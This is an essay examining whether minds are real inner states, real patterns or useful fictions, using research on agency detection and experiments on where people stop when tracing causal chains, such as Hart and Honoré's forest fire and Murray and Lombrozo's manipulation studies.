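# Whether the mind is a useful model or an illusion: agency detection and intentional explanation

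## The question and the terms it needs

People explain much of what happens around them by naming somebody's beliefs and goals, which philosophers call intentional explanation. Psychologists study a related habit called agency detection, which is the judgement, usually fast and prompted by perceptual cues such as movement, that an agent is present or caused an event. People do both with animals, machines, the weather and gods as well as with other people. According to one hypothesis, they attribute agency and mind so widely because a mind is a useful place to stop a causal explanation. Whether this hypothesis is true is largely a question for psychology, but experiments alone cannot settle the philosophical question of whether its truth would make minds any less real.

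### One event, two explanations

A child runs into the road and a driver brakes. Light from the child reaches the driver's retinas. Signals pass along the optic nerves to the visual cortex, then through the motor cortex and spinal cord to the muscles of the right leg. The foot presses the pedal, fluid pushes the brake pads against the discs, and friction slows the car. A bystander would explain it much more briefly by saying that the driver saw the child and didn't want to hit him.

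Both accounts of those few seconds are true, but they differ in how much work they take. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives the example of a thrown brick. Anyone can predict that the person it is flying towards will duck, but nobody will ever do so by tracing photons to the eye and neurotransmitters from nerve to nerve. The bystander's account also covers what would have happened in other circumstances. If the pedal had failed, the driver would have pulled the handbrake or swerved, and someone who knew what she wanted could have predicted this.

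From here on, an agent is a system whose behaviour aims at goals and adjusts to obstacles. The driver is an agent, but a boulder rolling towards the same child is not, because if a wall stops it, it stays there. Many philosophers use the word more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* says that, on the standard conception, agency is the capacity to act intentionally. On the standard theory, an action is intentional when the right beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out that starting from this narrower sense makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. The wider definition also leaves open whether an agent has any beliefs, which is one of the matters in dispute.

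Intentional explanation means explaining behaviour by the beliefs, desires and intentions behind it. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) examined systems whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict this way, a strategy he calls the intentional stance. Intentional explanation is narrower than explanation by purpose. Lombrozo's *Causal–explanatory pluralism* (2010) notes that a knife is sharp because someone honed it and also because it is for cutting. People who give the second explanation are describing the knife's purpose and don't think it wants to cut.

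The choice between the two kinds of explanation can change what people count as a cause. Suppose a gunman fires at a target and a bystander accidentally trips the bodyguard who would have stopped the bullet. The death depends on the bystander, who had no physical contact with the victim. In Lombrozo's experiments, people who understood an event in terms of goals or functions judged whether a factor was a cause mainly by whether the outcome depended on it, and gave relatively little weight to physical connection, while people who understood the event mechanically considered both.

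A causal chain is a series of events in which each helps to bring about the next. The chain that led the driver to brake can be traced back with no natural end. She braked because the child ran out, he ran out because a ball rolled through the gate, the gate was open because the latch had rusted, and so on, back past the building of the road. The causal stopping point is the event in the chain that people cite as the explanation without going on to ask what caused it. If the car had hit the child because the driver was reading her phone, most people explaining the accident would stop at the driver and leave out the latch.

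People choose where to stop when they trace causes back in time. They also choose among factors that operate at the same time, such as the phone, the wet road and the speed of the car. Among all the factors without which an effect would not have happened, only some count as causes for the purposes of responsibility. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992) sets out this distinction, which the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré wrote about. A preference for agents could affect either choice, and an experiment on one is only indirect evidence about the other.

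### Three things people attribute

"She saw the child and didn't want to hit him" implies that an agent was driving, that she had a particular belief and a particular desire, and, for most listeners, that she was having a conscious experience. These three things occur together in an alert adult, which makes them easy to confuse, but in other cases some can be present without the others.

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room cools and keeps it on longer if someone opens a window, so by the definition above it is a very simple agent. Hardly anyone thinks it feels the cold, but whether it has beliefs is more contentious. According to the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark*, Dennett is sometimes willing to treat even a thermostat as having beliefs relevant to its goals, because treating things that way produces correct predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports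 that most defenders of the standard theory of action would first want to know whether it has internal states with the right content.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on a prior choice, which they call a reference frame. For example, one can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having exactly that goal, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. Some further principle has to exclude such cases. Requiring an agent to adjust to obstacles excludes some of them, but Abel and colleagues reply that what counts as adjusting also depends on a choice. Their argument is informal, and they leave a proof to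 later work. Even if it succeeds, it does not make agency unreal. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but the injury it causes when it hits someone is the same in every frame.

Detecting an agent is different from attributing thoughts or feelings to it. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, observe that small children know a doll is not alive however human it looks, so a face is not enough to make anyone believe that an agent is there. A storm looks nothing like a body, yet people have explained bad storms by the anger of the weather or of some being who controls it. Explaining a storm this way is mental-state attribution, which means ascribing a particular belief, desire or feeling and goes beyond judging that an agent is present. According to the evidence they review, reasoning about what something thinks takes far more effort than noticing that it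 is pursuing a goal.

Belief, experience and action separate differently in sleep. Someone in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France and still wants a new job, though she is acting on neither and, on most views, is experiencing nothing. When she dreams, she has experiences again but continues to lie still.

Survey evidence suggests that ordinary people divide minds up too, though slightly differently. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 completed online surveys in which respondents compared 13 characters two at a time. The characters included an infant, a frog, a sociable robot, a dead woman, God and a man in a persistent vegetative state. Most surveys asked which character in each pair had more of one of 18 mental capacities. A factor analysis, which looks for ratings that rise and fall together, found two groups of capacities.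 They named one Experience, which included hunger, fear, pain, desire and consciousness, and the other Agency, which included self-control, memory, planning and thought. God scored high on Agency and low on Experience. The man in the vegetative state scored low on Agency but around the middle on Experience. According to Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007), that middle score is a sign that people disagree about whether he can experience anything.

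These results only partly match the three attributions. "Agency" in the survey means something like competence and self-control, far more than a thermostat has. Desire fell under Experience and thought under Agency, so the belief and the desire that explain the driver's braking would belong to different groups. The Experience factor accounted for 88 per cent of the variance and the Agency factor for only 8, but Agency still matters to people's moral judgements. Judgements of how much punishment a character would deserve for causing a death correlated with Agency at 0.82 and with Experience at only 0.22. Reluctance to harm a character correlated with Agency at 0.26 and with Experience at 0.85.

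### Four verdicts on what people attribute

Once someone has attributed a belief to the driver, one might draw any of four conclusions about it. The same four are possible for agency, the feeling of acting and conscious experience, and one can choose a different one for each.

| Verdict | Applied to the driver's belief that a child is in the road | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Real inner state | Some state of her brain has that content and helps to cause the braking | Finding nothing in the brain that matches the belief and does the causing |
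| Real pattern | Her actual and possible behaviour has a regularity that the belief captures more briefly than a list of movements could | Finding that predictions from the belief do no better than guesswork |
| Useful fiction | There is no such belief, but talking as if there were gives good enough predictions | Showing that the predictions succeed because the belief is really there |
| Illusion | She seems, to herself or to others, to have a state of a certain kind, and has none of that kind | Finding a state that is as it seems |

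The case for inner states rests largely on causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* sets out the argument, which many philosophers accept, that beliefs and desires could not explain what people do if they had no causal connection to bodily behaviour. Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett places at the strongly realist end of the debate, held that the pattern of someone's beliefs must ultimately be a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett sets a weaker condition. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete listing of them, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. A belief could meet both conditions, so it could be both an inner state and a real pattern.

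Interest in whether belief is real has revived recently. Zawidzki, discussing Krzysztof Posłajko's book *Unreal Beliefs*, says the question had been dormant since the 1990s.

A useful attribution may still be an illusion, and a dispute about centres of gravity gives a first reason to think so. An object's centre of gravity is a mathematical point with no mass or colour of its own, yet engineers could hardly work without it. Dennett had compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and two critics attacked the comparison from opposite sides. Peter Smith called such devices strictly false but useful simplifications, since the Earth and the Moon do not really attract each other as two points, though many calculations can treat them that way. Fred Dretske declared himself a realist about centres of gravity, because the resultant of all the separate forces does act through a point. The two critics agreed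 about the physics and the usefulness of the concept, but still disagreed about whether centres of gravity are real.

Sunrise is a stronger case because it involves an actual illusion. The Sun appears to climb above a stationary horizon, but it is the Earth that turns. Tables of sunrise times are still accurate to the minute, and someone who believes that the Sun circles the Earth could make steady money betting on them. The tables work because the Sun comes into view at regular times, even though its climb is an illusion. An idea's usefulness depends on what people can do with it, whereas calling something an illusion is a claim that it is not as it appears. An idea can therefore also be useless without involving any illusion. Dennett's example is the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, which is as well defined as any centre of gravity but of no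 use to anyone.

In this report, an illusion is something that is not the way it seems, but Dennett sometimes uses the word differently. In *Real Patterns*, an imaginary gambler defends his crude betting rule by saying, "If it were an illusion, I'd be broke." An illusion in Dennett's sense is a pattern with no predictive worth, such as those that astrologers find. Sunrise is an illusion in this report's sense, because the sun only seems to rise, but not in Dennett's, because the pattern is predictive. Anyone who calls something an illusion in this report's sense has to specify how it seems before the claim can be checked. Illusionists about consciousness, for example, hold that experience seems to have a felt quality which it does not have. Paul Churchland's position on belief shows that one can consider a model both useful and illusory. He expected neuroscience to do away with beliefs, but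 he also called everyday psychology "a marvelous intellectual achievement" for what it lets people understand and predict.

### The stopping-point hypothesis

The hypothesis that connects explanation with the reality of minds is really four claims.

1. When people trace the causes of an event, they tend to stop at an agent.
2. Stopping there is useful.
3. That usefulness explains why human beings evolved, or learned, to attribute agency and minds.
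4. This origin bears on whether the minds are real.

Each claim can fail independently and needs its own kind of evidence. Claim 1 is about behaviour, so psychologists can test it. *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains* (McClure, Hilton and Sutton, 2007) reports four experiments on chains that mixed human actions with physical causes and ended in something bad, such as a forest fire. Even if people prefer the human action as the explanation, the reason for that preference would still be uncertain. *Selecting explanations from causal chains* (Hilton, McClure and Sutton, 2010) asks whether statistical principles could account for it. If they could, people would be selecting whichever cause best predicts the outcome, and agents would just be common examples of such causes. A result from Gonzalez, Gerstenberg and Phillips points the same way. They showed people animated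 collisions and varied whether an object was animate while keeping its motion the same. Animacy made no difference to judgements of cause. This doesn't refute claim 1, because a single collision is not a long chain, but it counts against the view that agents attract causal judgements simply by being agents.

Claim 2 could be false even if everyone ends their explanations at agents. Blaming the driver may satisfy people but leave the road just as dangerous for the next child. *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation* (Usher, 2018) argues that a responsible agent is the earliest robust cause of an effect, meaning a cause that would still have produced the effect in somewhat different circumstances. This theory of responsibility supports claim 2 only if what makes someone responsible also makes her a good place for an explanation to end.

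Claim 3 is also about history, so it could be false even if claims 1 and 2 are true. People might have begun attributing minds in order to anticipate rivals and prey, and only later found that minds also provide a satisfactory place to end an explanation. Claim 3 does depend on claim 2, because if stopping at agents is of no use, its usefulness cannot explain anything.

Claim 4 is the one most often taken for granted, and a habit's useful origin can be evidence for or against the reality of what it detects. Eyesight evolved because it was useful, and it detects real things, such as a child in the road. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* argues that people extract real patterns from what they sense when they learn and update their internal models of the world. If so, a useful origin would support at least one kind of reality. But some habits may be useful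 even though they are often wrong. The supposed hyperactive agency detection device, an evolved mechanism that errs towards seeing agents, would be one, since a false alarm does little harm compared with missing a predator, which can be fatal.

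## Where people stop when they trace causes

The idea that people stop at human acts came from the study of law, well before psychologists tested it. A court has to decide which of the many factors behind a harm caused it, and judges have often said that they do this by common sense. In 1942, Lord Wright wanted judges to understand causation as "the man in the street" does (quoted in Summers's *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, 2018). Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959, second edition 1985) analyses this common sense and concludes that people single out abnormal conditions and voluntary human acts as causes. In this account, a fully voluntary act is also "a barrier and a goal". It is a barrier because people do not trace the cause of a later event back through it, and a goal because they do trace causes back to it, through any physical events in between.

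### A forest fire traced both ways

In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. As the flames are about to go out, B, who has nothing to do with A, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Someone tracing the causes back from the burnt forest reaches B first, and Hart and Honoré hold that the search ends there. In their view, B caused the forest fire and A did not, even though the forest would still be standing if A had not thrown the cigarette.

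Now suppose that a breeze revives the flames and B never appears. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the breeze is a mere condition on Hart and Honoré's theory, so people trace the fire back past it and the dry bracken to A. The breeze and the petrol have much the same physical effect, but somebody poured the petrol intentionally.

People who stop at B may still want to know why he did it. If they learn that he hoped to claim on the insurance, they go on citing B as the cause of the fire. The barrier principle is therefore compatible with asking for B's reasons. It rules out only tracing the fire back past B to something earlier, such as A's cigarette, and calling that the cause instead.

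Hart and Honoré's own account allows exceptions to the barrier. If someone leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York and a thief decides to take it, the owner's carelessness is still a cause of the loss, because thieves commonly exploit such opportunities. Lipton thinks the exceptions extend further. He discusses a case in which a defendant carelessly left a lift shaft open, and a lad pretending to be the lift operator invited the plaintiff to step into it. The defendant was not liable, and Hart and Honoré's principle implies that his carelessness did not cause the injury. Lipton replies that one can blame the lad and still say that leaving the shaft open was a cause.

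The philosopher Joel Feinberg pointed out that if X talks Y into killing Z, the principle implies that Y killed Z and X did not. That may be right about who did the killing, but it is much less plausible as an account of what caused the death, since X's persuasion brought it about through Y's will.

Lipton's alternative gives voluntary acts no special status. On his view, people call something a cause when it significantly raised the likelihood of the effect and also distinguishes what happened from some contrasting case. The contrast depends on what the inquirer wants to know. A peasant who asks why India had a famine this year and not last year stops at the drought. An official who asks why the famine struck India and not a country with food reserves stops at the government's failure to store food. Human acts still often count as causes, because people usually choose acts that make their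 intended results more likely. If Lipton is right, people's preference for acts should largely disappear once one controls for how much each candidate cause raised the probability of the outcome.

### What the experiments found

In four experiments, McClure and colleagues asked people to judge how well each cause in a chain explained the outcome, how much it changed the outcome's probability, and how far society could control causes of that kind. The threat of prison, for example, may deter arsonists but has no effect on lightning. People judged voluntary acts to be better explanations than physical causes, as Hart and Honoré would expect. Measures of the change in probability generally failed to predict this preference. Perceived social control did account for it, in that people thought voluntary acts more controllable and preferred the causes they thought controllable.

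This is a problem for Lipton, though perhaps not a fatal one, because he measures likelihood against a background that includes whatever the person acting foresaw, and a simple probability rating may miss that. The finding about control is also limited, because a correlation between ratings does not show which produces the other. People might think the arsonist is easier to control because they have already settled on him as the explanation.

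Hilton and colleagues looked more directly at where people stop. In their first experiment, the chains unfolded one event after another. People tended to prefer the more recent cause when every event was physical, but when the earlier cause was a human action, they traced causality through the recent physical event back to the person. This is the "goal" half of the principle, and the clearest evidence that a human act can lead people to trace causes further back than they otherwise would.

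Their second experiment compared covariation (how much more often the effect occurs with the cause than without it) and sufficiency (how far the cause is enough to bring about the effect). People's preferences followed their judgements of sufficiency more closely than their judgements of covariation. Sufficiency also partly mediated the advantage of voluntary causes, so people prefer the arsonist to the lightning partly because they think an arsonist is enough to get a forest burnt. Social control is one possible explanation for the rest of the preference.

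People also tend to favour the most recent event when they look for a cause. Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, varied where an event came in a chain and whether it was an intentional action, an unintentional action or a physical event. Later events received higher ratings overall. Intentional actions received higher ratings than the other two kinds, both as causes and as objects of blame. A second experiment repeated the result for intention and also found that people rated an action as considerably more causal when its outcome was easy to foresee. Xiao and colleagues have since rerun this second experiment with a preregistered plan and published the data, materials and analysis scripts.

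*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) has the most detailed numbers. Murray and Lombrozo ran seven online experiments in the United States, with 480 people in each. Each participant read one version of one of six stories, in which a first factor acts on a second and somebody dies. In the Manhattan story, Cedric is having breakfast outdoors when someone or something at the next table knocks that table over onto him. Participants then rated how much they agreed that each factor caused the death, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings across all six stories, using the Manhattan story as the illustration. The last row comes from the seventh experiment and the others from the first.

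| What happens | First factor caused the death | Second factor caused the death |
|---|---|---|
| A pigeon drops a nut into coffee, which splashes a dog; the dog jumps up and upsets the table | 4.69 | 3.64 |
| A pigeon drops a nut into coffee, which splashes a businessman; he upsets the table in order to kill Cedric | 3.07 | 6.03 |
| A tourist who wants Cedric dead drugs the dog, which jumps up | 6.60 | 3.21 |
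| A tourist who wants Cedric dead drugs the businessman, who then wants to kill and does | 6.42 | 4.52 |
| A tourist who wants Cedric dead drops a nut into the coffee, knowing that the businessman would sooner kill than be scalded; he kills Cedric on purpose | 5.87 | 5.66 |

The first two rows show something like a barrier. The pigeon does the same thing in both, but its rating falls from above the midpoint of the scale to below it when a deliberate killing comes between the nut and the death. The third row shows the goal, since people look past the dog to the tourist. In the last row, the businessman kills intentionally and undrugged, so his act should block the way back to the tourist, yet people rate the tourist slightly higher. Feinberg's persuader is in a similar position. An intentional act seems to screen off earlier accidents much better than it does an earlier person who planned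 the whole thing.

In another of the seven experiments, Murray and Lombrozo had the tourist and the businessman do everything by accident, and compared them with the pigeon and the dog. People did not hold the second factor significantly more or less responsible when it was human, based on the average of their ratings for causation, blame, moral responsibility and free will. This agrees with what Gonzalez, Gerstenberg and Phillips found with their animated collisions. When the businessman jumped up intentionally, even without foreseeing any harm, his average rose from 2.79 to 3.79. So the hypothesis that people stop at agents is too broad, and they stop at something closer to an intention.

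### When people look behind the act

Hart and Honoré restricted their principle to *fully* voluntary acts, which allows for cases where people ask what led to a decision. But the restriction could make the principle empty if people call an act less than fully voluntary whenever they want to look further back. We therefore need to examine what people find in these cases when they look.

Manipulation is the best-studied case. The businessman's causal rating fell from 6.03 when a pigeon set him off to 4.52 when he was drugged, and his blame rating fell from 5.55 to 3.38. The later experiments tested the components of manipulation separately. People held the businessman somewhat less responsible if the tourist intended him to jump up, and somewhat less again if the tourist also intended the death. Responsibility fell most with what Murray and Lombrozo call bypassing, causing someone to act without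 going through his normal reasoning and desires. When the businessman meant to kill, his average responsibility rating was 5.42 if the tourist used the coffee and 3.63 if he used the drug. Their explanation is that bypassing makes the death depend more robustly on the tourist's intentions and less on the businessman's.

When people trace the cause past the businessman, however, they find the tourist, another agent with a plan. The pigeon drew hardly anyone's attention away from the businessman. Manipulation therefore leads people to look beyond an intentional action, but it does little to undermine the idea that explanations end at intentions, because the explanation has only moved from one person's intention to another's.

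The same is often true of coercion. Murray and Lombrozo describe work by Woolfolk and colleagues in which hijackers force one hostage to kill another. The more effectively the hijackers closed off the hostage's alternatives, the less responsible people held him. Historians reason this way too, as in Norman Graebner's account of the Mexican War of 1846, which Dray (1986) cites in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*. Graebner argued that Mexico could only fight or capitulate, and that national honour ruled out capitulation. He therefore placed the cause entirely on the American side, in the impatience of President Polk and others for territory. Dray points out that this takes a value judgement, because a threat makes an act less than voluntary only when the threatened interests are important enough, as with a gun but not a frown.

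*Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation*, a review by Alicke, Mandel and colleagues (2015), reports that people often give too little weight to a person's situation when they assign blame, at least in Western cultures. East Asians tend to favour situational explanations more than Americans do. Since most of the research has used Western samples, some of the preference for stopping at individuals could be specific to Western cultures.

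People probably look past the act more readily when a child commits it. If a five-year-old burns down a barn with matches, most adults will want to know who left the matches out. Similarly, Lipton is most inclined to call the open lift shaft a cause if the lad found it an irresistible opportunity for mischief, and least inclined if the lad was so bent on harm that he would have found another way. The adult who left the matches out could also be called an enabler, which is a weaker word than cause. *Causes, Enablers and the Law* (Frosch, Cowley-Cunningham and Johnson-Laird, 2019) reports three experiments in which people rated acts that bring about a harm as causes, and acts that merely make it possible as enablers.

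Madness is the hardest case for the hypothesis, because the cause behind the act may not be an agent. Charles Whitman killed his wife and mother in 1966 and then shot people from a tower at the University of Texas, and doctors found a tumour in his brain. The law has long treated some mental conditions as excuses. Hart's *Legal Responsibility and Excuses* lists being unconscious, or being mistaken about what one is doing, among the conditions that free a person from punishment. But we can excuse someone without denying that he caused the harm. Martin and Cushman (2016) consider the possibility that people forgive uncontrollable acts partly because they see the person as less of a cause. If so, people can stop at the tumour instead of the person. Murray and Lombrozo report a study by Adam Feltz which suggests that this effect is weak. In it, a brain tumour that "manipulated" someone reduced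 his responsibility significantly less than a human manipulator did.

### Causation or blame?

Nearly all of these stories end in a death, a fire or some other harm, so readers may be using the word "caused" to assign blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* distinguishes looking for a cause to explain an event from looking for one to settle how far somebody's responsibility extends. If the experiments concern only the second, they provide little evidence about where explanations stop.

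Critics made this objection to Hart and Honoré long before anyone made it to the psychologists. Wright (2008), in *The Nightmare and the Noble Dream*, complains that their common-sense principles conflate natural causation with the attribution of legal responsibility. Thomson (1987), in *Causality and Rights*, gives an example in which A throws a brick at B, but it hits C, who is walking to the bus stop, and bounces off him into B's eye. Thomson thinks that C's walk did cause the loss of the eye, though C did nothing wrong and hardly anyone would mention his walk as the cause. In her view, Hart and Honoré described when people will *say* that one thing caused another, not what the causes are. This is less damaging to the hypothesis about stopping points than it sounds, because that hypothesis is itself about which causes people cite. The hypothesis does have a problem if people cite causes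 only in order to blame.

Some experimental evidence suggests that blame does affect the choice. In the first of four studies in Alicke's *Culpable Causation* (1992), a driver has an accident while speeding home to hide something. People named him as the primary cause more often if he was hiding a vial of cocaine than if he was hiding an anniversary present for his parents. His reason for speeding doesn't change the physics of the accident, so the difference must come from disapproval or something close to it. Alicke later developed a theory of "culpable control", in which wanting to blame someone leads people to exaggerate his causal role. Lagnado and Channon think their own results fit this theory better than its main rival.

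Causal judgements also affect blame. Cushman (2008) found that people judge whether an act was wrong mainly by the mental states behind it, but decide how much blame and punishment it deserves partly by whether it caused the harm. Someone who tries and fails to hurt a person even gets less blame if something else then causes the harm than if the harm never happens. A causal judgement therefore can't just be a judgement of blame. Hart and Honoré likewise insisted that causing something is only a reason for holding a person responsible. Dray repeats their example of a man in New York who carelessly starts a fire that spreads along a row of houses. The law there makes him liable only for the first neighbouring house, though he caused the damage to all of them.

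Judgments of causation and responsibility may be hard to separate in practice. In their first experiment, Murray and Lombrozo averaged ratings of causation, blame, moral responsibility and free will into a single score because the ratings were so closely related. In a passage quoted by Steward (2014) in *Causing Things and Doing Things*, Hart and Honoré treat "He did it" as the most basic case of responsibility, and "He caused a fire" as an extension of it to less direct effects. If they are right, people's idea of cause was tied to responsibility from the start, rather than being a neutral idea that blame later distorted. An experiment that tried to remove responsibility altogether might then be testing a different idea.

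Better evidence would come from causal chains that end in something good or indifferent, such as a repaired bridge or a moved chair. Strickland, Silver and Keil (2016) have come closest so far in *The texture of causal construals*. They asked people how many causes events had and how those causes were arranged, but not who was at fault. People estimated fewer causes for psychological events than for physical ones, though not fewer effects. They were also more inclined to see a linear chain of causes behind a physical event. Someone who thinks a decision has fewer causes than a landslide has a reason to stop at the decision, whether or not anybody deserves blame.

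## Why an agent can be a good place to stop

Goal-directed behaviour has a property that could make a person's decision worth citing in an explanation, even for someone who knew everything that led to it. Alternatively, people may end explanations at a decision only because they cannot see what led to it, in which case stopping there would reflect their ignorance and not be useful.

### Romeo and the iron filings

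William James described this property in 1890, in a passage that both Usher and Lombrozo quote. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, much as Romeo moves straight towards Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there. If a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it or goes round it. "With the lover it is the end which is fixed", James wrote, and the path can change.

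Psychologists call this equifinality, reaching the same end by different routes when circumstances change. The filings show the opposite, multifinality, because a change in their circumstances changes where they end up. In 1958 the psychologist Fritz Heider made equifinality a mark of personal causation, his term for bringing about an outcome intentionally. Suppose a man knocks a glass off a table. If the glass had stood a foot to the left, he would have missed it if he was only being clumsy, but reached a foot further if he meant to knock it off.

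Machines can show equifinality too. Lombrozo's example is an alarm clock that runs on mains electricity but has a backup battery, so it rings in the morning even if the power goes out.

### Causes that survive a change of circumstances

A related idea, robust causation, applies to causes of every kind, including those with no goal. Woodward (2006) calls it insensitive causation in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*. His main test is whether the effect would still have followed from the cause if background conditions had been different.

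Woodward takes his example of a fragile connection from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis writes a strong letter of recommendation, which gets someone a job. The candidate who would otherwise have got it moves to another city, and over the years people marry partners they would never have met. Their descendants exist, and eventually die, only because Lewis wrote the letter. But even with the letter, a particular descendant would never have been born if one great-grandfather had left a bar a little earlier. Every audience laughed when Woodward presented the claim that the letter caused such a death. People don't laugh at the claim that a point-blank shot caused a death, because the shot would have killed the victim in almost any ordinary circumstances.

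The number of steps doesn't explain the difference. We can add steps to the description of the shooting, such as the damaged heart and the brain's loss of oxygen, without making the death depend any more on background conditions. Equifinality is one of several sources of robust causation, but it doesn't explain the difference either, because a bullet cannot change course.

Whether a connection counts as fragile depends on which changes of background one considers. Woodward excludes far-fetched changes, and thinks people also give special weight to whether a connection would survive different human choices. This could make the argument circular. If people call a connection fragile merely because it runs through somebody's choice, its fragility cannot explain why they stop at choices. Woodward proposes to settle such disagreements by specifying the changes in advance, so that whether the connection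 survives them is largely a matter of fact. For choices, one would need to know how often people in a given position actually choose differently.

### On either side of an intention

Usher uses robust causation to explain what makes someone responsible for an effect. His account starts after the person has formed an intention. A driver who intends to turn right will steer around an obstacle and still turn right. Her perception and movement form a feedback loop in which she notices how far she is from the goal and acts to reduce the distance.

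He illustrates such a loop with a computer simulation of a chase. The prey moves at a constant speed and changes direction at random, while the predator moves faster and always heads for the prey's current position. The prey took different paths in twenty runs, but the distance between them always fell to zero. In the mathematics of changing systems, an attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many starting points. Catching the prey is an attractor for the chase, as the bottom of a bowl is for a marble.

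An intention is also fairly stable. The philosopher Richard Holton observes that people who have decided where to eat do well not to reconsider, even if they occasionally end up at a worse restaurant. So an intention tends to persist while the person works towards its goal, using feedback to correct for many of the disturbances on the way.

Before forming the intention, someone torn between helping a stranger across the road and hurrying to a meeting is more like a marble balanced on a ridge, where a tiny push decides which way it rolls. Usher calls this a bifurcation, though mathematicians more often use the word for a change in the whole landscape, as when one valley divides into two. Anyone who traces the causes back past this point reaches events that would have led to a different outcome if the circumstances had been slightly different.

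On this view, a responsible agent is the earliest source of robust causation over an effect, whether or not the laws of nature are deterministic. If they are, the state of the universe long ago fixed what the torn person would do, but only in the way that Lewis's letter fixed who would be born. Usher also requires that the agent can reason properly and that her action serves her long-term interests. These conditions are for praise and blame, but a causal explanation could end at someone who doesn't meet them.

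Many decisions, however, could not easily have gone another way. A driver who sees a fallen tree across the road will brake, and so would nearly anyone else. The tree causes the stop about as robustly as her intention does, so the explanation can go back past her to the tree without losing anything. Most people, asked why the car stopped, would probably mention the tree. The account therefore supports stopping at agents only when they could easily have decided differently.

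### Three bridges

In an invented example, Ruth might visit her brother, who lives across a river. Three bridges cross the river, each open on a given day with probability 0.6, independently of the others. If she decides to go, she tries one bridge after another, so she fails only if all three are closed. Her chance of arriving is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. A driverless tram whose rails cross only the first bridge arrives with probability 0.6.

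| What an observer knows about the first bridge | Chance that Ruth arrives, if she has decided to go | Chance that the tram arrives, if it has set off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.936 | 0.6 |
| It is open | 1 | 1 |
| It is closed | 0.84 | 0 |

Whether the tram gets across depends entirely on whether the first bridge is open. That bridge changes Ruth's chance of getting across by only 0.16, so an observer who knows her intention can largely ignore the bridges. Ruth also has the advantage if we count the combinations of open and closed bridges without weighting them by likelihood. She gets across in seven of the eight, and the tram in four. But her advantage depends on the bridges closing independently. If one flood gauge closes all three together, Ruth is no more likely to get across than the tram.

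Suppose a friend's earlier chance remark about her brother raises the probability that Ruth decides to visit from 0.08 to 0.10, and that she cannot arrive without deciding to. The remark then raises her chance of arriving by about 0.019, from about 0.075 to 0.094. The decision raises it from 0 to 0.936, an increase fifty times as large. An observer who wants one event that makes her arrival unsurprising should choose the decision.

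### Screening off

An intention can make earlier events unnecessary in another way. Once the observer knows that Ruth has decided to go, the remark doesn't help predict whether she will arrive. Her chance of arriving is 0.936 with or without it, so P(arrival | decision, remark) = P(arrival | decision). The decision screens off the remark from her arrival, meaning that once the decision is known, learning about the remark doesn't change the probability that she arrives.

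Screening off fails when the earlier event also affects the outcome by another path. Suppose a storm made Ruth worry about her brother and also cut each bridge's chance of being open to 0.3. Then her chance of arriving falls to 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, and someone who knows only her decision will be too confident. Screening off can also fail when the description of the intention is too coarse. "She decided to go" leaves out how much she wanted to, and a quarrel last week may help predict whether she'll give up at the second closed bridge.

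Even where screening off holds, it doesn't make agents special. The tram's departure also screens off whatever started the tram, and any link in a simple causal chain may screen off what came before it. Ruth's decision is a better stopping point because it also makes the arrival likely across many circumstances, while the events before the decision make little difference.

### Do people's judgements follow robustness?

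A theoretical advantage might not affect how people judge causes. In *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020) report four experiments on this question. The first used animations of a game in which a player threw a dart at a board with six rings. The two inner rings earned three dice, the two middle rings two dice and the two outer rings one. A computer then rolled the dice, and the player won if the total was at least six. The chance of winning was 1/6 with one die, 26/36 with two and 206/216 with three.

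Of the 102 participants, 52 rated how responsible the player was for the result and 50 rated how far the player had caused it. The main comparison was between wins with a total of exactly six, so that only the throw differed. Both kinds of rating rose with the number of dice. Whether the dart had landed in the better or the worse ring of a pair made no significant difference, which suggests that people were not simply rewarding accuracy. But extra dice make a win both more robust and more probable, so this experiment could not separate the effects of robustness and probability.

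Two causes can have the same average effect but differ in robustness, as Grinfeld and colleagues show with two imaginary drugs for an illness from which 20 per cent of untreated patients recover. Drug X cures 60 per cent of patients under either of two equally likely background conditions. With Drug Y, 100 per cent recover under the first condition but only 20 per cent under the second, the same as without treatment. Drug Y's average recovery rate is therefore also 60 per cent, since (100 + 20)/2 = 60. (The printed sum has 80 in place of 100, which would give 50.) Drug X is more robust because it works under both conditions.

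The second experiment applied this idea to free kicks in football. Some players curled the ball round the wall of defenders, and others shot straight at the wall and scored only if a gap opened. Participants compared players with equal scoring rates. Those who had watched each player's earlier kicks rated the curlers as more responsible and praiseworthy for a goal. When participants read the scoring rates instead, the difference was not significant among 20 people and only just significant among 46 (p = 0.045). Curling a ball also takes skill, which might explain the effect instead of robustness.

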